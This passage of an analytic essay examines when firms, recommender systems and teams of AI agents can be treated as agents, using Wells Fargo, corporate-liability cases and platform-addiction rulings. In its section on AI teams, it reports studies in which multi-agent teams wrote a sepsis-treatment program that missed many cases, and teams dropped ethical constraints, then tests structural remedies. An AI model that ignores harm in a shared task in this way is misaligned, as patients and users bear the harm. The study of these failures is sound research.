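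The baseline is also weak because it ignores the intervention. A similar network trained to predict pollution directly from the changes in citizens' preferences, without giving the countries any goals, might have done just as well. The agent description would prove useful if it predicted better than such a network on interventions unlike those in the training data.

### Information that only the group has

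Another approach is to ask whether a group carries information that its members do not carry separately. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten AI agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

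Identical agents do badly at this because together they overcorrect. If the target is 500 and the total is 600, ten agents that each subtract 20 will bring the total down to 400. To do well, the agents have to respond differently from one another.

One of Riedl's tests measures how much information the group's current error gives about its next error, then subtracts the information each member's guess gives separately. A positive result means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do. Signs of such group-level structure appeared even when the agents had only the rules of the game. Giving each agent a persona made the agents behave in consistently different ways. Only groups whose agents were also told to consider what the others might do developed complementary differences that served the goal.

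*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that anyone who claims a multi-agent system exceeds the sum of its parts should support the claim with a test of this kind. That would discourage loose claims, but a group can pass the test without being an agent. When two switches control one stairwell lamp, neither switch's position alone shows whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together do, even though the switches are not an agent. These tests also measure only prediction over time, so they do not show what an intervention would do.

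### What each claim recommends

For someone who wants to change a system, the three claims about what it wants suggest different remedies.

| Claim | Firm | Feed | Model-tool-user loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a real intention | Give the board reasons, or threaten the company with a penalty | Give reasons to whatever holds the intention, in practice the company | Agree on a new plan with the user and the model together |
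| The system has a stable control tendency | Change the target, the scorecard, the permitted methods or who sees the results | Stop using viewing time as a signal, or limit how often a topic can recur | Delete saved notes, or hide the user's reactions from the model |
| Only the parts have aims | Replace or retrain managers and staff | Replace the ranking model or the engineers, or teach viewers to use the controls | Switch to another model, or warn the user about flattery |

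Reasons and penalties work only on something that can take them into account. A board can read a letter about teenagers' sleep, but a ranking model that predicts clicks has no input for it. In Nadia's loop, a friend could reason with her or type an argument to the assistant, but a reason can't reach the loop any other way. For feeds and loops, then, the interventions in the first row mostly have to be directed at the company or the user.

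Penalties also require someone to detect the offence. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, simulated a group in which some members had a private reason to report falsely. Checking 10 per cent of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. When checks could not distinguish false reports from true ones, none of the four penalty levels had any effect. These reporters were simple simulated agents. In a separate trial, language models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so that trial could not test how penalties affect them.

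Han also compared the effect of better members with that of a better structure. In one task, 16 clues together identified one of 12 answers, and each AI worker saw only a few of them. Software checked the workers' notes and combined them into a shared table. The group was right 26 per cent of the time with three workers who saw two clues each, and always right with four workers who covered all 16 clues between them. A small language model with the full table scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times its size without the table, because the larger model could not reason from clues it had not received.

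On three other tasks, how much the structure helped depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from it, since it could do the same sorting and checking itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do part of that work, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. So whether to replace the members or change the structure depends on where the failure is.

### The remedies at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo tried remedies that fit all three claims, which makes it a useful case, though not a clean experiment.

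| Remedy | Claim it fits | What happened | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing offenders | Only the parts have aims | From 2007 to 2013, allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 to 1,469 a quarter | Staff may have reported more of it, and the managers who set the goals stayed |
| Requiring deposits in new accounts | The bank has a control tendency, so change the measurement | Some employees moved customers' money between accounts to fake the deposits | Some may have done this before the requirement |
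| Slower growth in sales goals from 2013 | The bank has a control tendency, so change the target | Allegations fell to 958 a quarter by early 2016 | The bank was also policing misconduct more closely |
| A limit on the bank's growth from 2018 | The bank has a real intention, so penalise it | The bank met the regulator's conditions in 2025 | The regulator also required changes in how the bank was run |

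Dismissals did not stop the misconduct at Wells Fargo, but individuals still influenced it. The bank's directors describe Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles region until 2009, as an aggressive sales manager. The bank then sent her to Florida, where by September 2012 customers had put money into only about 71 per cent of new accounts, compared with 77 per cent across the retail bank. Branch staff who moved also took improper methods with them, so replacing people can spread a practice as well as end it.

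A causal model without a bank-level agent explains much of the growth. Regional leaders pointed out that each year's goals built on the previous year's sales, which included accounts that customers did not need. Suppose customers of one branch want 900 new accounts a year, and the branch opens 1,000. If the branch meets a goal that rises by 10 per cent a year, it opens 1,100 accounts the next year and 1,210 the year after, so unwanted accounts rise from 100 to 200 and then to 310. If the bank instead set each goal 10 per cent above the 900 wanted accounts, the goal would stay at 990 and the branch would open 90 unwanted accounts a year.

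This model shows which link to change. It doesn't require the bank to want unauthorised accounts, and the dismissals suggest that it did not.

An agent description does help explain how employees got around the bank's checks. In one case the bank gave sales credit for a new account only if it contained $100, and an employee moved money to make the account look funded. Some employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers for its surveys. One branch manager's instructions led staff to delete at least 192 customers' numbers. These actions had little in common except that each protected someone's sales results or ratings from a check. We can explain them together if we suppose that the employees wanted to meet their targets, and Bennett required a useful ascription to unite cases in this way. We can also predict that the next check will fail if employees can pass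 it without the customer's cooperation.

The agents in this description are employees and branch managers under pressure. Saying that Wells Fargo as a whole wanted the accounts adds no predictions and hides a disagreement inside the bank. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, argued that the goals were too high, while Carrie Tolstedt and her senior colleagues treated such objections mainly as attempts to negotiate lower goals. An outsider who knew only what "the bank" wanted could not have predicted that Stevens would support a change and Tolstedt would resist it.

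In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management and completed an outside review. It lifted the restriction in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Meanwhile, other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent, while Wells Fargo's barely changed, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. By comparison, the bank was fined $185 million in 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

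The restriction gave the company as a whole a strong reason to change. A bank with its own intentions might respond to that, but so would directors who personally disliked falling behind their rivals. The restriction also required structural changes, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

### Teams of AI models

Researchers can rerun a team of AI models under different rules, which they can't do with Wells Fargo. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

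One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

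The simplest way to treat the team as an agent is to assume that it will choose what one of its members would choose alone. That prediction was badly wrong for some models. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for programs the same model wrote alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

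The researchers then changed the team's structure. In some versions, agents reviewed one another's work, and in others a dedicated reviewer or the manager reviewed it. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Naming a safety lead without the document was the next most reliable remedy on the sepsis task, but it worked better with some models than with others.

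To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Change from the ordinary team | Improvement in share of sepsis cases caught | Improvement left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
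|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the benefit of a safety lead seems to come from having someone test the whole program and act on the result. The document probably works by making the programmers more cautious. The researchers call the underlying problem diffusion of responsibility, because agents in a team often kept to their own tasks even when they saw harm they would have corrected alone.

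This is good evidence about what helps such teams, since the researchers changed the structure themselves. It is weaker evidence about why, because they did not control which runs included testing. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The results fit the example of the two departments. A team of agents with the same training and goals did not behave like a single agent with those goals, but changing the team's structure brought it closer. An earlier paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found the same kind of gap across 12 tasks. Its teams did better than single agents at the business goals but worse at following ethical rules, partly because agents working on narrow subproblems dropped constraints that applied to the whole task.

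The one-agent description fits even less well when each agent works for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had four agents compete for the same testing machines before a software deadline. A single agent seeking the most value for the group would finish the most valuable changes first. When one agent served all four users, it finished the more valuable of any two changes first 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Separate agents did so only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Yet once each Opus 5 agent knew the release manager's priorities, the team achieved about as much as it did with a leader.

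In a simulated clinic, the agents mainly needed clearer instructions. Teams of Opus 5 agents, each representing one caller, successfully handled 70.5 per cent of urgent cases. This rose to 95.3 per cent after Paliskara and colleagues told them to find a place for every urgent patient that day, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. A single agent without these instructions managed 84.3 per cent. In the episodes run both with and without a messaging channel, Opus 5 teams did better without it. The researchers found no single remedy for all their settings, which suggests checking which step a team is missing before appointing a leader.

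These findings may not carry over to companies. Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that prompts, memory and permissions hold AI teams together, whereas human organisations also depend on trust, identity and employment. A human safety lead might fear for their career or defer to a powerful manager, as some of Tolstedt's subordinates did.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who refuses to treat a system as an agent may fail to notice that it is compensating for an intervention. For example, a regulator might ban a feed from using one signal and declare success, while the company's engineers switch to a substitute. People may also be less careful with a system they do not recognise as an agent, as Crook argues about recommenders.

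The opposite mistake, inventing a will for the whole system, can lead to bad predictions. For example, an observer who believed that a Chinese video app was defending its level of late-night viewing would not have expected the lasting rise that followed the app's sleep reminders. Inventing a will can also hide the people who made the decisions. A finding that "the bank wanted growth" is much less useful than one that names the executives who set the goals, heard the objections and kept the goals anyway.

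Guarding against the first mistake often costs little. Suppose watching for substitutes after a ban costs a regulator a tenth of what an unnoticed substitute would cost. If watching always finds the substitute, it is worth doing whenever the chance of one is above 10 per cent. The regulator does not need to decide whether the company, its engineers or the software would be responsible for the substitute, so she can take this precaution without making the second mistake.

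Once she finds a substitute, she needs to know where it came from. If engineers chose it, she can question them and read their test results, but if the software learned it from the remaining data, replacing the engineers will not remove it.

### When the label adds nothing

Calling a system an agent adds nothing when an existing causal model answers the question just as easily. For example, anyone who knows how Instagram's controller for declared interests counts recent videos can predict what a faster counter or a different limit would do. Saying the controller wants a balanced feed would not improve the prediction, and it might suggest that the controller would find another method if an engineer switched off the counter.

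The label is also useless when someone chooses the goal after seeing the result, for example by saying that a company wanted market share if it cut prices and profit if it raised them.

Treating the whole as an agent is most useful when the detailed causal model is missing and the system has many ways to reach the same result. An outsider who cannot see a company's meetings might predict that it will replace a banned signal with another that keeps people watching. She should also write down what a simpler model predicts, in which managers only follow the old formula and would therefore remove the signal and accept the loss of viewing time. If the company repeatedly finds substitutes that were not in the formula, the agent description has predicted something the simpler model missed. She would still have to look inside the company to learn whether the goal belonged to the company or to one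 determined manager.

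## What follows for responsibility, legal fault and moral standing?

If a regulator learns that a company, rather than one determined manager, kept replacing a banned signal, she knows whose goal it was. Whether the company was at fault and whether anyone owes it consideration for its own sake are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Property | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
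| Stable control tendency | The system corrects for disturbances to some variable | A thermostat |
| Intention | The system represents an outcome or plan, commits to it and chooses means | A four-year-old hiding a biscuit |
| Responsibility | The agent can judge right and wrong, knows enough and can choose | An adult who leaves a child in a hot car |
| Moral standing | What happens to it matters for its own sake | A newborn baby |

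Having moral standing, responsibility or intentions does not guarantee having the other two. A newborn has moral standing but no plans or responsibility, and an adult may be responsible for a child's death without having intended it.

### How courts find a company's state of mind

Many legal wrongs require knowledge, dishonesty or intention. English courts traditionally looked for these in the few senior people who count as the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop charged full price for washing powder the company had advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords decided he was too junior to count as Tesco, so the company could blame him and escape conviction.

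This rule favours large companies, whose senior officers may know little about daily work. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to cover a wider group of senior managers, though only for economic crimes.

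American federal courts go further and attribute to a company the state of mind of any employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule does not cover cases in which no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

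The doctrine works better for knowledge than for intention. The bank's offence had to be wilful, and the appeals court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, rather than adding up innocent employees' beliefs. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine innocent employees' knowledge to establish that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. If one clerk knows that an invoice has gone out and another knows that the work never happened, the company has the information to discover the error, but the clerks' combined knowledge does not amount to a decision to cheat anyone.

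Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes a model called "systems intentionality", in which a company reveals its intentions through its systems, policies and practices. Under this model, the company also knows whatever anyone would have to know for the system to work as designed. Suppose a firm bills customers every month for advice but employs nobody to give it. One wrong bill could be a mistake, but if the billing routine never checks whether advice was given, and the firm keeps using it after complaints, that is evidence that the firm intends to charge for advice it doesn't give.

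Her model fits intentions that can survive changes of staff, but it risks repeating the error in Beer's maxim by treating whatever a system produces as what the company wants. The best protection against this is to ask how the system came about and what the company did when it learned of the harm. A firm that repairs the billing routine as soon as someone notices the fault probably never intended the charges.

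The High Court of Australia considered such a system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College enrolled students whose fees were covered by government loans. Its recruiting agents had an incentive to sign up unsuitable people, so the college used to phone new students to check their enrolments and, before the debt fell due, withdraw those who had not engaged with the course. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, which increased its revenue and left many people with debts for courses they never took. The court unanimously upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. It also upheld the liability of Blake Wills, a senior manager who knew the essential facts, even if he did not regard the conduct as unconscionable.

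The case supports Bant's approach, and Justice James Edelman drew on her work in a separate opinion, but the court as a whole did not adopt systems intentionality as the test for every corporate state of mind. The case was also easier than most because the statute expressly applies to a "system of conduct" and does not require proof that the company intended to exploit anyone.

### When software makes the decision

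Courts take a company's state of mind from its employees, and Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, worries that companies will escape liability as software replaces those employees. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he adapts Clark and Chalmers's argument that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. He argues that if an algorithm does for a company what memory or judgement does for a person, the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

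Singapore's highest court took a narrower view in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case market prices were missing. In 2017 a fault at the exchange emptied most of its order book, and the program sold ether at roughly the fallback price to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it.

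Nobody on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had not expected anyone to buy at that price by mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. At 250 times the market rate, such a trader would obviously have thought they were a mistake.

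The majority's rule suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote, and the court stressed that the program in this case always gave the same output for the same input. The rule is much less useful for software that learns. An engineer who trains a recommender to predict clicks may have no belief about the routine it learns, so examining the engineer's beliefs would usually reveal nothing about it. Diamantis's proposal would help where the software holds the relevant information and the company relies on it, for instance if a bank's model has marked certain borrowers as unable to repay and the bank lends to them anyway.

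Treating a company's software as part of its mind cannot add a state that the software lacks. The algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained polarised its simulated users without representing polarisation. Owning it would not give a company an intention to polarise people, but the company could still be negligent if it failed to test for the effect.

### What the platform cases turned on

Courts and regulators have now made several findings about addictive design, and they rest on different grounds.

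| Finding | Main grounds | Did it depend on an intention to harm? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 (Meta and YouTube) | Negligent design, knowledge of the danger, failure to warn | No | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico jury, March 2026 (Meta) | Misleading statements about safety | No | Meta says it will appeal |
| New Mexico judge, August 2026 (Meta) | Harmful effects on the public | No, though the judge referred to purpose | Meta says it will appeal |
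| European Commission, February to November 2026 (TikTok and Meta) | Design, and for TikTok also poor risk assessment and weak safeguards | No | Preliminary |

The Los Angeles plaintiff started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found both companies negligent, assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jurors added $3 million in punitive damages after finding "malice, oppression, or fraud" (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

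KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) goes further and says the jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built addictive services. Negligence does not require that intent, and in California "malice" can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The evidence of intention was mainly about attracting children. One internal Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." A company that plans to recruit children and knows that its product may harm them can be at fault without aiming at the harm, much like Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows the water is poisoned and keeps pumping.

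In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a wrong that traditionally covers acts such as blocking roads and polluting rivers. He wrote that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). The purpose he named was engagement, and the harm was a side effect. He ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

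The judge did not order Meta to change the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he thought the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, prevented him from doing so. A court can therefore find fault with a feed and still be unable to change the feedback loop that produced the harm.

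EU law focuses more on duties of care than on states of mind. In February the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and its recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Eunews (2026) reports a similar conclusion about Instagram and Facebook in July. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission objected to TikTok's "For You" feed in November on the grounds that the company had not properly assessed the risk of rabbit holes or introduced effective safeguards.

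Further American verdicts may be slow to come. In August Meta settled with nearly all the states that had sued it, for up to $18 billion over ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial did not go ahead because Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in November (The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026)). A $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico in October was about data privacy, so it is not evidence about addictive design.

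None of these findings required anyone to decide whether an algorithm wanted something. They concerned what companies built, knew, said or failed to check.

### Who can deserve blame?

Legal liability does not always imply moral blame. Some laws make a food producer pay for contaminated food even if it took every reasonable precaution. For an agent to be fit for moral responsibility, List proposes three conditions:

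- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

Control in this sense requires more than a stable control tendency. A thermostat controls a room's temperature but cannot choose whether to. An intention is not enough either, because a dog may intend to steal a sausage without being able to consider whether it should.

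List thinks some companies meet all three conditions, because their procedures let them consider moral objections and act on the answer. Outsiders can give such a company reasons and demand reasons back. A ranking model that only predicts responses fails the first condition. Nadia and her AI assistant also fail it as a pair. Nadia can consider objections herself, but nothing in their loop considers them on behalf of both. Language models are harder to classify. They can discuss right and wrong fluently, but this does not show that moral judgements guide what they do.

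A common objection is that only a conscious being can deserve blame. As Fourie notes, Velasquez held that intentions literally reside in conscious minds. On that view, a company that is not conscious cannot have a guilty mind. Even people who accept corporate intentions may doubt that a company can be sorry. It can publish an apology, but perhaps only some of its staff feel remorse.

The objection that companies lack consciousness is strong against retribution, but much weaker against other ways of holding them to account. If punishment is supposed to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, a company that feels nothing is not a proper target, and the cost of a fine falls on shareholders, employees or customers. But people also blame one another to demand an explanation, compensation and a change of conduct, and a company can provide all of these through its procedures.

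Another worry is that blaming the system excuses the people in it. Executives can say that the culture was at fault or, in List's phrase, that "the algorithm did it". List answers that people remain responsible when they carry out the act knowingly and without coercion, when they authorise it, or when they design the organisation or the software. A manager who tells staff to fake deposits, a director who approves the sales goals and an engineer who ignores a failed safety test can each be held responsible for what they did.

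He adds that these individual shares of responsibility may still not cover the whole harm. He uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which arises when a system that is only a minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. Such a gap is a reason to want another responsible party, but it does not make the system responsible, just as a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does merely because nobody else is.

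List therefore recommends preventing responsibility gaps in advance. He would allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. For AI systems in such settings, he would accept either legal representatives who take on full responsibility or strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even without fault. This seems the most practical answer for now, because an injured person can get compensation even while philosophers disagree about the status of machines.

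Blaming a company need not reduce anyone else's blame. Wells Fargo agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion over its sales practices, and its former executive Carrie Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. Letting the blame of individuals excuse the company is at least as common a mistake as the reverse. Wells Fargo blamed individuals when it dismissed branch staff but kept its sales goals, which protected both the system and the managers who ran it.

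### An impossibility result

A recent theorem appears to show that some responsibility must go missing when people and autonomous AI systems work in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individual people and machines:

1. Anyone with a share must have causally contributed to the outcome.
2. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
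3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 100 per cent.

They measure an AI system's autonomy as the product of two fractions, which are roughly how much of its behaviour falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of what it believes is hidden from the supervisor. If the least autonomous AI system in the loop scores Λ, they argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). They can reach 100 per cent only if

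Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

For three members the limit is 0.667. The paper applies it to invented systems, including these:

| System with a three-member loop | Autonomy Λ | Sum of the maximum shares | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital advice | 0.175 | 2.475 | None |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 | None |
| More autonomous trading | 0.700 | 0.900 | 10% |

Audits cannot remove the leftover 10 per cent unless they also make the AI systems less autonomous. If people review the AI's output but the AI does not adapt to their reactions, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

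The result depends on strong assumptions. Each AI system must act on a mixture of a policy its supervisor would approve and one of its own. The loop must settle into a single equilibrium, and each member must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if, and only if, it affects that outcome. The proof also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, so it leaves out developers and executives, who in List's terms designed or authorised the loop and would often be the first people to question. Tests on 3,000 synthetic systems agreed with the theorem, but Tibebu and Shemtaga say the tests check only the model's internal consistency.

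The second requirement is the least convincing. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He can foresee her death with a probability of 1/6, so the rule would cap his responsibility at about 17 per cent. Yet if she dies, almost everyone would hold him fully responsible, because he had no right to take the risk.

The limit on foresight is also doubtful. According to the published argument, the less information one member has about another, the more improbable the outcome must seem, but this does not follow in general. A developer may be unable to predict any single reply in a conversation and still know, from thousands of earlier conversations, that 95 per cent of such conversations end in flattery.

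The fourth requirement treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, but courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga also accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a group. Their theorem is best read as an argument against one way of dividing responsibility. It does not show that autonomous systems make accountability impossible.

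### Consciousness and moral standing

Moral standing is the separate question of whether a system's own interests count. Fourie points out that a newborn is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. A company can sign contracts, though it may have no experiences at all. It has rights to own property and go to court because it could not do its work without them. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring the status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, so that they could compensate for the damage they cause. This status would let victims sue a robot without implying that it can suffer.

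On most views, having interests of one's own requires consciousness, or at least a capacity for good and bad experiences. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues tentatively that group agents are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts affect one another as a unified whole. A company's staff exchange only words, figures and gestures, so they are less integrated than the densely connected cells of a brain. The standard version of the theory also holds that when one candidate for consciousness contains others, only the most integrated is conscious, which would mean the individual people and not the company.

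Eric Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists hold that consciousness depends entirely on how physical things behave and interact. Most would accept that rabbits are conscious, and that an intelligent alien could be, even if its brain were spread across detachable limbs or consisted of millions of insects. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the same general features as these creatures. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information and together monitor the country's condition, defend its borders and respond to threats. A materialist who denies that the country is conscious has to say what it lacks. Schwitzgebel allows that materialism may be false.

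Integrated information theory supplies a possible answer, but it has a consequence that is hard to believe. If only the most integrated system can be conscious, people could lose consciousness because the group around them became slightly more integrated than they are, even if their brains didn't change. Many scientists also reject the theory for other reasons. Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker where it moves from a broad resemblance to a probable conclusion, because nobody knows which features of a brain matter. His aliens are also imaginary, so intuitions about them are poor evidence. For now, it seems more plausible that groups are not conscious than that they are, but neither argument comes close to proving its conclusion.

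Both views accept that groups pursue goals, but they disagree about which kinds of physical organisation produce experience, so goal pursuit cannot decide between them. Instagram's controller for declared interests pursues a goal in a minimal sense, and few people would think it feels anything when a feed goes wrong. A patient in pain may be pursuing no goal, yet her pain matters. Some philosophers hold that real desires are enough for moral standing, even without consciousness. On that view, a company with plans of its own might have some moral claim on others, but only if it has desires in the relevant sense, and a stable control tendency is not enough to establish that.

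Whether a company has moral standing of its own makes little practical difference to most decisions about it. A court that considers dissolving a bank has to count the effects on employees, pensioners and customers either way. The bank's own standing would matter only if something remained to weigh after the court had counted all those effects.
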